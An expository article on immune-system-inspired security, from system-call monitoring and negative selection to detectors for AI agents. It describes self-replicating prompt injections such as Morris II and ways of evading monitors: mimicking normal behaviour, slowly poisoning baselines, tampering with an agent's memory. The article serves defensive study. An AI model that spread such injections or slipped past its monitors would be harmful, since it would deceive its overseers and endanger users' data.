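# Immune-system-inspired defenses against self-replicating software

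## What computer security borrowed from the immune system

Immune-inspired security methods protect computers by imitating how a vertebrate's body fights infection. A program of this kind learns which patterns are normal for the system it protects. Following immunologists, engineers call these patterns self and all others nonself. When the program detects nonself, it raises an alarm, acts on it, and records the intruder so that it can respond faster next time. Work on such programs began in the early 1990s and first targeted self-replicating software, meaning any program, instruction text or AI agent that causes more copies of itself to run.

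A virus attaches its code to another program. When someone runs that program, the virus code also runs, searches for uninfected files and copies itself into them. A worm spreads between machines over a network without attaching itself to another program. Forrest and Beauchemin (2007), in *Computer immunology*, distinguish the two slightly differently, by whether a person has to help, for example by opening an attachment. That difference matters a lot to defenders because software that spreads without a person's help can spread much faster.

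Language models also let self-replicating attacks spread as plain text. An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools such as email, files or a command line. It receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text, so an attacker can plant a sentence in an email and the agent may follow it as an order. This is called prompt injection. A self-copying prompt is an injection that also gets the agent to write the same text into its output, where another agent may read it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) identifies three parts in one example, Morris II: wording meant to give the text priority over other instructions, an order to reproduce it, and a harmful payload. Morris II's makers showed it working in a controlled email test, and nobody has observed it spreading on public email systems. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed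 that GPT-Red, a model it trained to attack its own models, had also found self-replicating injections, but only in simulation (Cross, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*). Worms are changing as well, and *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm that learns as it spreads* (Mogensen, 2026) describes a research prototype.

### Signatures and anomalies

Security products recognise attacks in two main ways, and the *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (2007), from the US government's standards institute, NIST, gives the usual definitions. One way is to match signatures, which are patterns that correspond to known attacks, such as an email with the subject "Free pictures!" and an attachment named freepics.exe. This works very well against attacks that somebody has already analysed but badly against new ones. An attacker could evade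 the signature in this example by renaming the file freepics2.exe.

Anomaly detection learns a system's normal behaviour and raises an alarm when activity departs from it. The detector monitors the system for a training period, typically days and sometimes weeks, and builds a profile of normal activity. The profile might record, for example, that web traffic takes up 13% of the network's capacity during working hours. The detector then compares current activity with the profile. This can catch an attack nobody has seen before, but it can also flag a monthly maintenance job that moves large files and did not run during training.

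A false positive is an alarm at something harmless, and a false negative is an attack that raises no alarm. Reducing one usually increases the other. NIST observes that many organizations choose to reduce false negatives, which means their analysts spend more time sorting through false alarms.

The body uses something like both methods, and it moves from one to the other automatically. Its first response to an unfamiliar microbe is slow, but that response leaves behind cells that recognise the microbe quickly the next time. Hofmeyr and Forrest, in *Architecture for an Artificial Immune System*, complained that the network intrusion detectors of the 1990s lacked this automatic step, so an operator had to extract each signature by hand.

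### The body's defense, as engineers understood it

All living things devote significant resources to identifying and neutralizing threats from other species (Nicholson, *The immune system*, 2016). Computer security engineers needed only an outline of how mammals do this. Hofmeyr's *An Interpretative Introduction to the Immune System* (2000) provides one for researchers who know little immunology, and the account below mostly follows it.

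The body's outermost barrier is skin, followed by conditions such as temperature and acidity that make the body a poor place for foreign organisms to live. The next defense is the innate immune system, which a person has from birth and which does not adapt to particular microbes. Molecules called complement stick to certain bacteria and either burst them or mark them to be swallowed by scavenger cells called macrophages. Healthy cells have surface proteins that keep complement off. The innate response typically happens in the first few hours of an infection and gives the adaptive immune system time to respond.

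The adaptive system consists mainly of lymphocytes, white blood cells that circulate by the trillions with no central control. Each carries many identical receptors, which bind to molecular shapes that roughly complement their own. A cell activates when enough of its receptors have bound. Because the fit need only be approximate, one lymphocyte can detect a small family of similar shapes. *Computer Immunology* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and Somayaji, 1997) cites an estimate that the system must be able to detect as many as 10^16 patterns, while the entire body is built from about 10^5 genes. (Geneticists now count closer to 20,000 protein-coding genes.) The body makes up for having so few genes by shuffling gene segments at random to make receptors, and by constantly replacing the lymphocytes. Hofmeyr estimates that the whole set is replaced in about ten days, so a microbe that goes undetected today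 may still be detected next week.

Random receptors are dangerous because some will fit the body's own proteins. The lymphocytes called T cells therefore mature in the thymus, an organ behind the breastbone that contains most of the body's proteins. Immature T cells that bind to any of these proteins die, a process called negative selection. According to Forrest and colleagues, only about 2% of the T cells that enter the thymus emerge as working cells, though nobody knew how many of the losses were due to this screening.

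B cells, the other main class, make antibodies. An activated B cell moves to a lymph node and divides rapidly, with a very high mutation rate, so its offspring have slightly different receptors. The cells that bind best to the microbe survive and multiply. Some release their receptors into the blood as antibodies, which mark the microbe for macrophages or block it from attaching to the body's cells. Others become memory cells. A first infection can take up to three weeks to clear, but a second by the same microbe often produces no symptoms. Memory is also approximate, so exposure to harmless cowpox protects against smallpox.

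But a B cell can mutate after screening and turn against the body, and T cells screened in the thymus can still react to body proteins that never appear there. So a B cell that binds to a target also needs a second signal, from a helper T cell that has been through the thymus and recognises the same intruder. Without that signal, the B cell dies. Helper T cells in turn need a second signal from the innate immune system, which immunologists think sends it where tissue is damaged. A T cell that reacts to the body's own proteins will mostly meet them in healthy tissue, where it gets the first signal without the second and dies. This safeguard relies on intruders being rarer than the body's own proteins, and a large enough initial dose of virus can defeat it. When these safeguards fail, the immune system attacks the body, causing autoimmune disease. According to Hofmeyr, this affects at most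 five percent of adults in Europe and North America.

Viruses live inside cells, where B cells cannot reach them. Molecules known as MHC carry fragments of protein from inside a cell to its surface, and killer T cells destroy cells that display foreign fragments. Each person has only a few types of MHC, and some viruses have evolved fragments that certain types cannot carry. These types vary from person to person, so no such virus can escape detection in everyone.

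Most of the pairs below come from Hofmeyr and Forrest. The first row follows *Principles of a Computer Immune System* (Somayaji, Hofmeyr and Forrest, 1997).

| In the body | In the computer |
|---|---|
| Skin and innate immunity | Passwords, file permissions, firewalls |
| Protein fragment | String of bits that describes, for example, one network connection |
| Lymphocyte with its receptors | Detector: a stored pattern that raises an alarm when something observed matches it |
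| Chemical binding | Approximate matching of two strings |
| Screening of T cells | Negative selection: making detectors at random and discarding every one that matches self |
| Second signal | Costimulation: a required confirmation, at first from a human operator |
| Memory cell | Long-lived detector that needs only one match |
| MHC types that vary between people | A different encoding of the data on each machine |
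| Autoimmune reaction | False alarm, or the response to one, that harms legitimate activity |

The engineers built on the idea that the immune system tells self from nonself, a simplification that immunologists already disputed. Hofmeyr points out that many foreign microbes are harmless and that attacking them can injure the body, so the immune system's task is to separate harmful nonself from everything else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Biological Notion of Self and Non-self* goes further, arguing that findings about transplants and autoimmunity do not fit a strict division and that the immune "self" begins to look like a metaphor.

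### Two programmes, in New Mexico and at IBM

In the early 1990s, a human expert had to take apart the code of each new computer virus and choose a signature, a sequence of perhaps 16 to 32 bytes found in every copy of the virus but probably not in legitimate programs. The work could take hours or days. In *A Biologically Inspired Immune System for Computers*, a 1994 paper from IBM's research laboratory, Kephart argued that this method was close to collapse. Analysts knew of about 2,000 viruses for DOS, then the standard operating system of personal computers, and two or three more appeared every day. The count had grown exponentially and, if the trend continued, would reach about 10 million by January 2000. Kephart told readers to treat the extrapolation very skeptically, but thought that even tens of thousands of viruses would be a severe burden.

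The other worry was that self-replicating software could spread faster than defenses were updated. The Internet worm of 1988 reached hundreds or perhaps thousands of machines in less than a day, while antivirus updates went out monthly and many customers ran software more than a year out of date. Kephart used a threshold from epidemiology to explain why networks would make this worse. An outbreak eventually dies out if each infected machine infects 0.9 others on average, but an epidemic is likely if the average is 1.1. More connections between machines raise that average.

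IBM developed a system to automate the virus analyst's work. It lures an unknown virus into infecting decoy programs, extracts a signature and a repair method from the infected decoys, and passes both on.

Stephanie Forrest, a computer scientist at the University of New Mexico, was working with the immunologist Alan Perelson on models that represent molecules as strings of ones and zeros. Their 1994 paper with two co-authors adapted the screening of T cells into an algorithm for detecting changed files. Somayaji, in *Learning from the Immune System*, calls it the first attempt to apply specific models of the human immune system to a computer. IBM wanted to identify viruses quickly, while the New Mexico group wanted a computer to recognize its own normal state so that it could also detect unauthorized users and corrupted data.

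Kephart doubted that this could be sufficient. A body's chemistry stays stable for life, and rejecting a harmless foreign substance does it little harm (blood transfusions and transplants came too late to influence evolution). Computer users, however, install new programs all the time. If a defense rejects a legitimate one, they can lose hours or days of work and may be tempted to switch the defense off. A defense therefore has to treat software as harmless until there is evidence otherwise. I.B.M.'s design treated an unfamiliar file only as a reason to check for behaviour typical of viruses.

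The objection is strong if "self" means a list of files, but weaker if it means something that changes less often, such as the behavior of running programs, which Forrest and colleagues had moved on to by 1997. They also took the problem of false alarms seriously, and preferred to let an attack past one layer of defense because another layer might catch it. NIST later found that the opposite choice was common.

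### The design principles of 1997

Somayaji and colleagues argued that conventional security wrongly assumes people can correctly specify security policies, write programs and configure systems. These assumptions fail in practice, they wrote, partly because vendors, administrators and users keep changing the system. If some flaws will always remain, it makes sense to study the immune system, which works with unreliable parts. They drew eleven principles from it.

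Several of the principles borrowed from the immune system concern how to arrange the parts of a defense. Detection should be distributed, with each detector able to act on what it finds locally, so that no central point can fail and disable the rest. The defense should have several layers that use different mechanisms, and every part should be disposable. Microbes infect immune cells too, so no layer should be considered secure, and the components have to monitor one another.

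Researchers who borrowed from the immune system wanted to detect intrusions nobody had catalogued (anomaly detection), and accepted that they would miss some. Accepting imperfect detection lets a designer make detectors less specific, so that each catches more kinds of intruder but is less efficient at catching any particular one. Since no machine can hold enough detectors for every possible intruder, it should hold a random sample and keep replacing it, as the body does. The researchers also wanted to establish identity through behaviour, instead of through a secret as cryptography does. The immune system inspects protein fragments that show what a cell is making. As the computer equivalent of these fragments, the researchers chose short sequences of system calls, the requests that a running program makes to the operating system.

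Diversity protects a whole population of computers. If each has its own detectors, or its own variant of the software, an attack that gets past one will not necessarily get past the next. The paper uses the term "numbers game" for the problem of scale. Intruders multiply, attackers trade their tools freely, and one success can soon lead to thousands of compromised machines, so the defense has to be able to multiply as well. The remaining principle is automated response and repair. Computers would increasingly have to handle security problems without waiting for a person, though the paper says it may not be desirable to make them as independent as an immune system.

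Disposability seems the hardest of these to carry over. The body can kill an infected cell because it has plenty of others, but Kephart pointed out that each program on a person's computer has a unique function and can't be replaced without a backup. Somayaji and colleagues faced the same difficulty when they sketched a network that isolates, reboots or shuts down suspect machines. The design would work only if most of the machines were roughly interchangeable.

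The principles were also easier to adopt one at a time than together. Ten years later, Forrest and Beauchemin could name no system that combined all the mechanisms researchers had borrowed, and in many cases researchers had borrowed only the highest-level concept. They had put most of their effort into detection and much less into what to do afterwards.

Somayaji and colleagues thought the most important limit of the analogy was that an immune system serves survival, while computer security also has to keep secrets. An intruder that copies a password file and leaves everything running does none of the damage an immune system evolved to detect. Morris II carried this kind of payload. The infected assistant kept writing emails but added sensitive information from its user's messages to them.

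## Choosing what counts as normal

Before a defense can learn what is normal, its designers have to decide what it will watch. A defense that looks for altered files will miss an intruder who only copies a password file, but one that watches running programs could detect the program that opens the file and sends its contents elsewhere. The ideal data would stay much the same during legitimate use and change in every attack. Files, system calls and network connections each fall short of this in a different way.

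### Files, system calls and network connections

The New Mexico group's first method, in 1994, defined self as the contents of files. A virus has to change a program's file to infect it, so checking file contents can catch even a new virus. But Kephart's objection applies, because the check cannot distinguish an infection from an update that the user installed. It also misses attacks that take over a running program without changing its file.

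By 1996 the group had moved to system calls, such as requests to open a file or start another program. Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues reasoned in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996) that a stored program is unlikely to do damage until it runs, and that it then does so through system calls. They monitored only programs with full control of the machine, because these are the most dangerous and have a narrow, fairly stable range of behaviour. An attack will usually change a program's pattern of calls if it injects new code or forces the program to run code it rarely uses, but an intruder who logs in with a stolen password may leave that pattern unchanged.

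A worm must contact other machines to spread, so network connections are the obvious place to look for one. LISYS, a network detector that Hofmeyr and Forrest built, defined self as the usual connections on a local network. These connections vary with what people are doing and change when someone adds a machine or a service. Watching them also misses attacks that stay on one machine or arrive through a connection that looks ordinary, such as an email to a mail server.

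### Recording a program's system calls

Suppose a mail program makes seven calls when it delivers a message: open, read, write, close, open, write, close. A monitor records this behaviour by sliding a three-call window along the list, one call at a time, and storing each sequence. Later, an attacker makes the program call exec, which starts another program, at the point where it should have opened the mailbox.

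| Window | First run (stored) | Later run | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | open, read, write | open, read, write | yes |
| 2 | read, write, close | read, write, close | yes |
| 3 | write, close, open | write, close, exec | no |
| 4 | close, open, write | close, exec, write | no |
| 5 | open, write, close | exec, write, close | no |

Three of the five windows don't match anything in the store. A foreign call causes a mismatch in every window that contains it, so one such call could produce six mismatches if each window is six calls long. The monitor ignores the details of each call, such as which file the program opens. If the attacker kept the calls in their usual order and changed only the file name, all five windows would match.

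Forrest and colleagues stored pairs of calls instead of whole sequences. For each call, they recorded which calls came one place later, two places later, and so on up to k places. A run of L calls contains k(L − (k + 1)/2) such pairs. In the example, L is 7 and k is 2, which gives 11 pairs. The later run has four pairs that the first lacks: exec directly after close, write directly after exec, exec two places after write, and close two places after exec. The mismatch rate is therefore 4/11, or 36%. Checking pairs takes less computation than checking whole sequences but is less strict, because a sequence that has never occurred will pass if each of its pairs has occurred somewhere.

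### The 1996 experiment and its successors

The group tested the method mainly on sendmail, a Unix program that delivers mail, with some tests on lpr, which handles printing. To cover as much of sendmail's legitimate behaviour as possible, they wrote 112 messages that differed in length, content, forwarding and other ways. Delivering these took over 1.5 million system calls. With a window of six, the calls produced only about 1,500 distinct pairs, and almost no new ones appeared after the first 3,000 calls. The group estimated that these pairs made up about 0.00005% of the possible patterns, leaving many others that could reveal an attack.

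When the group compared other programs, such as ftp and a web server, with sendmail's database, between about 5% and 32% of the patterns failed to match. Attacks on sendmail produced lower rates. One attack sends an overlong error message that overwrites part of the running program with the attacker's code, and its mismatch rate ranged from 1.5% to 4.2% over four runs. Another uses an old mail alias to overwrite files and produced only 24 mismatches, or 0.3%. An attack on a different program, lpr, had a rate of 1.4%. The group also set up a harmless fault in which two accounts forwarded mail to each other endlessly. A mismatch is a sign that something unusual has happened, but the rate is a poor guide to harm, because this fault's rate of 1.8% was higher than those of the successful alias and lpr attacks.

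The experiment gave little information about false alarms. Whenever a normal message produced a mismatch, the group added it to the database, so the final count for normal mail was bound to be zero. The group acknowledged that they had not yet tried the method on a mail server in regular use. In *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998) later collected normal behaviour both by exercising programs deliberately and by recording them in live use.

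Recordings of programs in live use showed that normal behavior varies from site to site. Forrest, Hofmeyr and Somayaji (2008), in *The Evolution of System-call Monitoring*, report that the profile of lpr at an MIT laboratory eventually stopped growing, as sendmail's had, but that only 29% of its sequences also appeared in the profile from the University of New Mexico. In pH, a later version of the system that slows suspicious programs down, profiles of the same programs on three machines with the same operating system differed in 22–25% of their pairs. This is the kind of diversity that the 1997 principles called for, but it also means that each site has to do its own training, because a vendor can't ship a finished profile with the software.

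In 1996 the group did not expect to detect race conditions, in which an intruder seizes a file in the moment before a program restricts access to it, but their 2008 retrospective lists race conditions among the attacks that had produced abnormal sequences. The group also found that six calls was a good minimum window length, and that mismatches from real attacks usually came in clusters. The monitor therefore raised an alarm only when enough mismatches occurred close together. This reduces false alarms, but the monitor can miss an attack that causes few mismatches or spreads them out. A skilled attacker can also avoid detection by imitating normal sequences.

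Other researchers replaced the list of sequences with neural networks, Markov models and other statistical methods. According to Forrest and colleagues, an early comparison found that the choice of data affected the results much more than the choice of method. Recording more information about each call seems to have helped more than changing the method. Sekar and colleagues recorded where in the program's code each call came from, which cut false positives, improved detection and shortened training about tenfold. Tandon and Chan added the details of each call, such as file names, and caught more attacks, but their system ran 4 to 10 times more slowly.

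### Contaminated, outdated and incomplete baselines

If a worm is already running when a monitor begins training on a live machine, the monitor will store the worm's system calls as normal. The 1996 method is especially vulnerable because it records only whether a pattern occurred, not how often, so a single occurrence makes the pattern acceptable from then on.

Methods that average over many examples can tolerate more contamination. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) built a detector for AI agents that fail at a task without reporting an error. At each step, it measures how far the numerical activity inside the model is from the average over trusted, successful runs. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random bad run above a random good one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). When they added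 failed runs to the trusted set, the score stayed at about 0.84, even with 30% contamination. A second detector, which compared the text of the runs, fell from 0.857 to 0.753. This is probably because most steps in a failed run are normal and barely move an average taken over steps, while the text detector treats each run as a single item. The added runs were ordinary failures, and an attacker who could choose what went into the training data would presumably do more damage.

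Some researchers avoided the training period by working out the permitted sequences from the program's code. The monitor then never raises a false alarm on legitimate code, and an attacker has no training data to contaminate. But the monitor accepts everything the code allows, including functions that nobody at the site uses, such as debugging access that an administrator forgot to switch off.

Even a clean baseline goes out of date. Forrest and colleagues tied each database to one version of a program, its configuration and the way people used it, and made no provision for any of these to change. Software that updates weekly may start producing new sequences every week. Retraining after each update creates another chance for an attack to be included in the training data. Continuous learning avoids separate training periods, but it may come to treat an intruder's activity as normal if the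 intruder introduces it slowly enough.

Small changes can greatly affect how well a detector works. Naagarajan and Streif tested their agents on customer-service tasks in which a second language model played the customer. When they replaced that model with another, the text detector's score fell from 0.805 to 0.547, close to chance, while the detector based on internal activity kept working. Making the agent's choice of words more random lowered the internal detector's score only from 0.818 to 0.793, and retraining brought it back to 0.814. A new version of the underlying model would be a much bigger change than this.

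In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on recordings of one agent program and tested four of them on a different program running a different model. Three still scored above 0.84, but the fourth fell to 0.662, mainly because of a count of files in the temporary directory. The original program put files there in every session, but the count was zero in 57% of the new program's sessions.

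Rare but normal activity can cause false alarms even if nothing changes. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes a baseline for cloud audit logs that ignored the hour of day and raised alarms at nightly backups. Separate baselines for each account, table and hour caught 29 of 39 data thefts of one type and added no false positives. However, finer baselines need more data because each hour needs its own examples. In the same study, a model of event sequences added 1,425 false positives a day before any triage, and the recommended configuration leaves it out.

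### What is normal for an AI agent?

System-call monitoring relies on a program's code staying the same while it runs, with each call at a fixed place in the code. But an AI agent may write a new script for every task, so its system calls depend on what it was asked to do.

Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, tried the old method on an AI agent. The attacks in their test changed the agent's own memory, instructions or configuration files, which influence what it does in later sessions. The researchers trained a detector of six-call sequences on 176 ordinary runs, with separate profiles for four types of work, such as coding and research. It flagged all 55 attacks, but also 58 of 60 ordinary runs that were not in the training data. A single unseen sequence was enough to flag a run. Waiting for a cluster of mismatches would probably have cleared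 some of the ordinary runs but missed some attacks.

| What the detector checks | Attacks flagged | Ordinary runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Six-call sequences | 55 of 55 | 58 of 60 |
| Changes to the agent's own files | 52 of 55 | 32 of 60 |
| Fixed rules about system events | 43 of 55 | 21 of 60 |
| Graph of processes and files | 35 of 41 | 35 of 47 |
| Size and timing of writes, by type of work | 20 of 23 | 7 of 60 |
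| Decision tree, also trained on attacks | 15 of 23 | 3 of 60 |

The detectors in the last two rows, which appear to perform best, could assess only 23 of the 55 attacks because the rest did not involve a write they could measure. The file check flagged exactly the 32 ordinary runs in which the agent had updated its own files as intended.

Chen and colleagues argue that more detailed recording would not fix this. Their records identified which process had changed which file in every case they compared. But a malicious update to an agent's memory can be the same operation, by the same process, on the same file as a legitimate one, and a detector that receives identical input in both cases has to give the same answer. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of how to find unauthorised agents on company computers, describes the same difficulty. Its test included an ordinary script with the same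 shell commands and pattern of connections as an agent, and only the remote service that the script contacted distinguished the two. An agent is also designed to do what its user asks, so its behaviour alone cannot show whether anyone authorised it.

Baselines do much better on agents with a narrow job. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, studied one agent that directs patients to hospital departments and another that files purchase requests. Both call a limited set of tools in a fairly fixed order. TraceAegis works out from normal runs which tools follow which, then uses a language model to summarise when each sequence makes sense, for example that knee pain leads to orthopedics. With the two best of the five language models they tried, it caught between 93% and 97% of abnormal runs. Judging from the published figures, it also flagged about 3% to 8% of normal runs. In a company's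 internal test on an agent with a five-stage workflow, it detected 132 of the 140 sequences that testers had tampered with.

These results probably depend on the fixed workflow and would be hard to reproduce with a general assistant. TraceAegis also never discards a relationship it has learned between tools. That makes sense if all the training runs are clean, but if one contains an attack, TraceAegis will also keep the relationships it learned from that attack.

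A detector can handle more varied work by checking whether the actions suit the task. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) trained a small neural network on 5,752 good action sequences, each paired with its task. On a test set in which another model had inserted out-of-place steps, the network caught 91% of the altered sequences, and 94% of its alarms were correct. Accuracy was lower for sequences of more than ten steps, and agents now do much longer tasks. Some of the inserted steps were fairly easy to notice, such as a check for phone-tower maintenance in the middle of a request about a customer's account. The network also caught 86% of the bad runs in a separate security benchmark, but that benchmark had no normal runs, so the false-alarm rate there is unknown.

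Detectors can also combine what an agent was told with what it did. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *AgentSight* that existing tools record either an agent's prompts or its system calls, and cannot connect the two. King and colleagues measured how much the combination helps, using 4,047 recorded sessions. When an attack secretly copied credentials into a log, detectors that had only the agent's messages and tool descriptions averaged 0.586, barely above chance, while those that had only system calls averaged 0.976. For attacks that planted misleading references in retrieved text, detectors with only the messages did better, at 0.906 against 0.703. Using both gave at least 0.83 on all twelve types of attack. Most of these detectors learned from labelled attacks, so they are not baselines of normal behaviour in the immune-system sense. On the system-call measurements that best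 separated harmless from malicious sessions, typical sessions of both kinds looked the same, and only the extremes differed.

Detectors with scores like these can still raise many false alarms. When Naagarajan and Streif set their combined detector to flag 10% of good runs, it caught 63% of the failures. If one run in a hundred failed, only about 6% of the detector's flags would be correct.

Two other systems rely less on what an agent usually does. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) traces where each value in a tool call came from, such as the user's request or an untrusted web page, and compares this with known legitimate runs. The address on an outgoing email might be fine if it came from the user but suspicious if it came from a web page. However, the agent itself reports these origins, so they aren't fully reliable. *AgentBouncer* (2026) uses a language model to judge whether each request for access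 is safe and necessary for the task, so an action can be acceptable even if it is new. Because even simple commands produce many system calls, querying a model about every request would be too slow and expensive. AgentBouncer therefore first checks a list of 60 kinds of access that it always allows.

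## Making detectors by negative selection

Unlike the system-call monitor, negative selection stores patterns that don't occur in normal data and raises an alarm when one of them appears. There are usually far more abnormal patterns than normal ones, but storing abnormal patterns lets each detector work alone. Different machines can therefore hold different detectors, and a machine with even a single detector can act on a match straight away. A machine with only part of a list of normal patterns couldn't do this, because it couldn't tell whether an unlisted pattern was abnormal or belonged to the missing part.

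### The 1994 algorithm

In *Self-Nonself Discrimination in a Computer* (1994), Forrest, Perelson and colleagues presented negative selection as a way to detect changes in files. Their program cuts a clean file into strings of equal length, which make up self. It then generates random strings of the same length and discards every one that matches a self string. The remaining strings become the detectors. The program then regularly compares the file's current strings with the detectors, and any match means the file has changed.

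The first example is a 32-bit file, cut into the strings 0010, 1000, 1001, 0000, 0100, 0010, 1001 and 0011. The program draws four random candidate detectors: 0111, 1000, 0101 and 1001. It discards 1000 and 1001 because both occur in the file, and keeps 0111 and 0101. If the file's last string later changes from 0011 to 0111, it matches the detector 0111 and the program reports a change.

In this example, two strings match only if they are identical. That rule would be useless for longer strings, because a 32-bit detector would match only one string in about 4.3 billion. Forrest and colleagues therefore used r-contiguous matching, in which two strings match if they agree in at least r neighbouring positions. In their second example, r is 2 and the self strings are 1011, 0111, 0011 and 0000.

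| Candidate | Comparison with self | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | Agrees with 0000 in the last three positions | Discarded |
| 1100 | Agrees with 0000 in the last two positions | Discarded |
| 1101 | Agrees with no self string in two neighbouring positions | Kept |

The detector 1101 matches any four-bit string that starts with 11, has 10 in the middle or ends with 01. That covers eight of the 16 possible strings.

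The method cannot detect deletions, because removing a string from the file does not create a new string. Like the system-call monitor, it must start from clean data.

### The cost of a detector set

The cost depends mainly on P_M, the probability that two random strings match. For strings of l symbols, drawn from an alphabet of m symbols,

P_M ≈ m^(−r) × [(l − r)(m − 1)/m + 1].

The first factor is the chance that r given positions all agree. The bracket accounts for the places where a matching run can begin. A run can begin at the first position, or at any of the next l − r positions if the position just before it disagrees, which happens with probability (m − 1)/m.

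A detector misses a random changed string with probability 1 − P_M, so N_R independent detectors all miss it with probability (1 − P_M)^N_R. If P_f is the failure rate that the user will tolerate and P_M is small, the number of detectors needed is

N_R = −ln(P_f)/P_M.

A random candidate survives screening only if it fails to match every one of the N_S self strings, which has probability (1 − P_M)^N_S. The number of candidates the program must generate is therefore

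N_R0 = N_R/(1 − P_M)^N_S.

In the main worked case, strings are 32 bits long and r is 8, which makes P_M 0.0502. Catching 90% of random changes then takes 46 detectors. With 128 self strings, only about one candidate in 730 survives, so making those 46 detectors should take about 34,000 candidates. The average over 1,000 trials was 34,915. (Forrest and colleagues give 269 as the number of candidates for a single detector in this case, but their formula gives about 730.)

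These 128 strings hold only 512 bytes of data. With eight self strings, making the same 46 detectors takes 69 candidates, and the number of candidates needed grows exponentially with the size of self. Forrest and colleagues saw one benefit in this, because an attacker who alters a file would have to do the same work to make new detectors that ignore the change.

Users need far fewer candidates if they make detectors more specific as self grows. The number of candidates needed is lowest when P_M is close to 1/N_S. If P_M is 1/128 in the case above, catching 90% of changes takes about 295 detectors, which can be made from only about 800 candidates. P_M can't be exactly 1/128 because r has to be a whole number, but r = 10 and r = 11 give values on either side of it, and both need fewer than 900 candidates. However, each check of the file then involves more than six times as many detectors.

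The formulas overestimate detection. With 128 self strings, the 46 detectors missed 15.7% of random changes, not the predicted 9.4%. D'haeseleer, Forrest and Helman (1997), in *A Distributed Approach to Anomaly Detection*, explain that a larger set of self strings leaves fewer valid detectors to choose from, so the chosen ones overlap more and cover less.

D'haeseleer and colleagues also corrected the 1994 paper's conclusion that 46 detectors could protect a data set of any size. The paper had based this on the formula for N_R, which does not contain N_S. But a detector set has to contain enough information to distinguish self from most other strings. For random data and a 10% failure rate, D'haeseleer and colleagues calculated that this takes about 3.3 bits per self string. Forty-six detectors of 32 bits contain 1,472 bits, enough for at most about 440 self strings. Real files have more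 structure than random data and may need fewer detectors. Reducing the failure rate from 10% to 1% only doubles the minimum number of bits.

### Tests on program files

Forrest and colleagues also tried the method on real programs. In one test they compiled a C program and represented each instruction by one of 104 symbols, which gave them 37 strings of 32 symbols. With an alphabet this large, a detector only had to match a string in one position. When they changed a single symbol, 50 detectors detected the change 38% of the time and 100 detectors did so 76% of the time. An added loop was much easier to detect because it shifted everything after it, and two detectors were enough to detect it 74% of the time.

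They then infected DOS program files with Timid, a simple virus that changes a program's first five bytes and adds 300 bytes to the end. One of the files, more.com, contained 655 strings of 32 bits. With r set to 9, two detectors missed 27% of infections, while ten missed none in 100 trials. The infection produced about 76 nonself strings, and the detectors had to match only one of them.

Making the ten detectors took an average of 7,274 candidates. The formula predicts about 100 million, because it treats self as a collection of random strings. Machine code is repetitive, so it rules out far fewer candidates than random data would.

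The same regularity probably made the Timid virus harder to detect, because virus code resembles other machine code and screening removes detectors that match the protected program's code. If Timid's strings had been random, two detectors should have missed it only about 2% of the time.

The Timid test showed that randomly made detectors can catch a virus without any information about it, but a checksum, a short number calculated from a file's contents, would have caught the same infections with much less work. D'haeseleer and colleagues reply that negative selection also shows which string changed, allows several machines to share the checking, and can be set to tolerate small changes. These features help little if a user just wants to know whether a file has changed, and they accept that conventional methods may be more appropriate for such strict checking.

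### Holes

Some nonself strings escape detection no matter how many detectors the program makes. In the example with four self strings, only one of the 16 possible candidates, 1101, survives screening. It matches eight of the 12 nonself strings. The other four are holes, strings that no detector can match without also matching self.

One of these holes is 1000. Any detector that matches it must start with 10, have 00 in the middle or end with 00. But the self string 1011 starts with 10, and 0000 has 00 in the middle and at the end, so screening removes every such detector. In general, two self strings that agree in r − 1 neighbouring positions can create holes that start like one of them and end like the other. Forrest and colleagues had recognised in 1994 that a virus assembled from pieces of self would go unnoticed, though they thought one would be very hard to write.

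Lowering r makes each detector match more strings but also creates more holes. D'haeseleer and colleagues counted the holes for 250 random 32-bit self strings.

| r | Detectors needed to catch 90%, chosen at random | Detectors needed, chosen to reduce overlap | Holes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 410 | 313 | 2,649 |
| 10 | 196 | 153 | 24,911 |
| 9 | 94 | 76 | 2,150,714 |
| 8 | 45 | Impossible | 518 million |

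At r = 8, the holes, which no detector can match, make up about 12% of all 32-bit strings, so no set of detectors can catch 90% of changes. The formula for the number of detectors needed doesn't account for holes, so it still gives 45.

Holes are useful when the training data are incomplete, as they nearly always are for anything that changes. Stibor (2006) argues in *On the Appropriateness of Negative Selection for Anomaly Detection* that a detector set without holes would raise an alarm at every normal string missing from the training data. Holes tend to lie close to self, so many of these strings should fall into them. That helps when the defense monitors a running program, where small deviations are usually harmless. It is a disadvantage when the defense scans files for viruses, because virus code is more likely than a random string to fall into a hole.

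The holes also have to be in the right places. Stibor tested this with points on a square, each encoded as 16 bits, eight per coordinate. The normal points formed a cluster, so the holes should have filled the gaps inside it. They did so only when r was between 8 and 11, and r = 10 worked best. When r was below 8, the bits a detector matched spanned less than a whole coordinate, and the holes appeared far from the cluster. When r was above 11, detectors covered parts of the cluster and would have raised false alarms there.

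D'haeseleer and colleagues suggested shrinking the holes by using several values of r at once, or by having each machine rearrange the bits differently before matching. The second method can backfire. Stibor, Timmis and Eckert found that random rearrangement breaks up the regions of normal data and scatters the holes across the whole space, so the detectors no longer surround the normal data.

### A test on network traffic

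Describing a network connection takes more information than the short strings in the file tests could hold. Kim and Bentley, in *An Evaluation of Negative Selection in an Artificial Immune System*, tried negative selection on 15 to 20 minutes of recorded traffic. They described each connection by 33 fields, such as its duration, the number of packets, and errors in the opening exchange, and encoded each field as one of ten values. They took 192 connections from internal computers to outside mail servers, using 154 to screen detectors and keeping 38 for testing.

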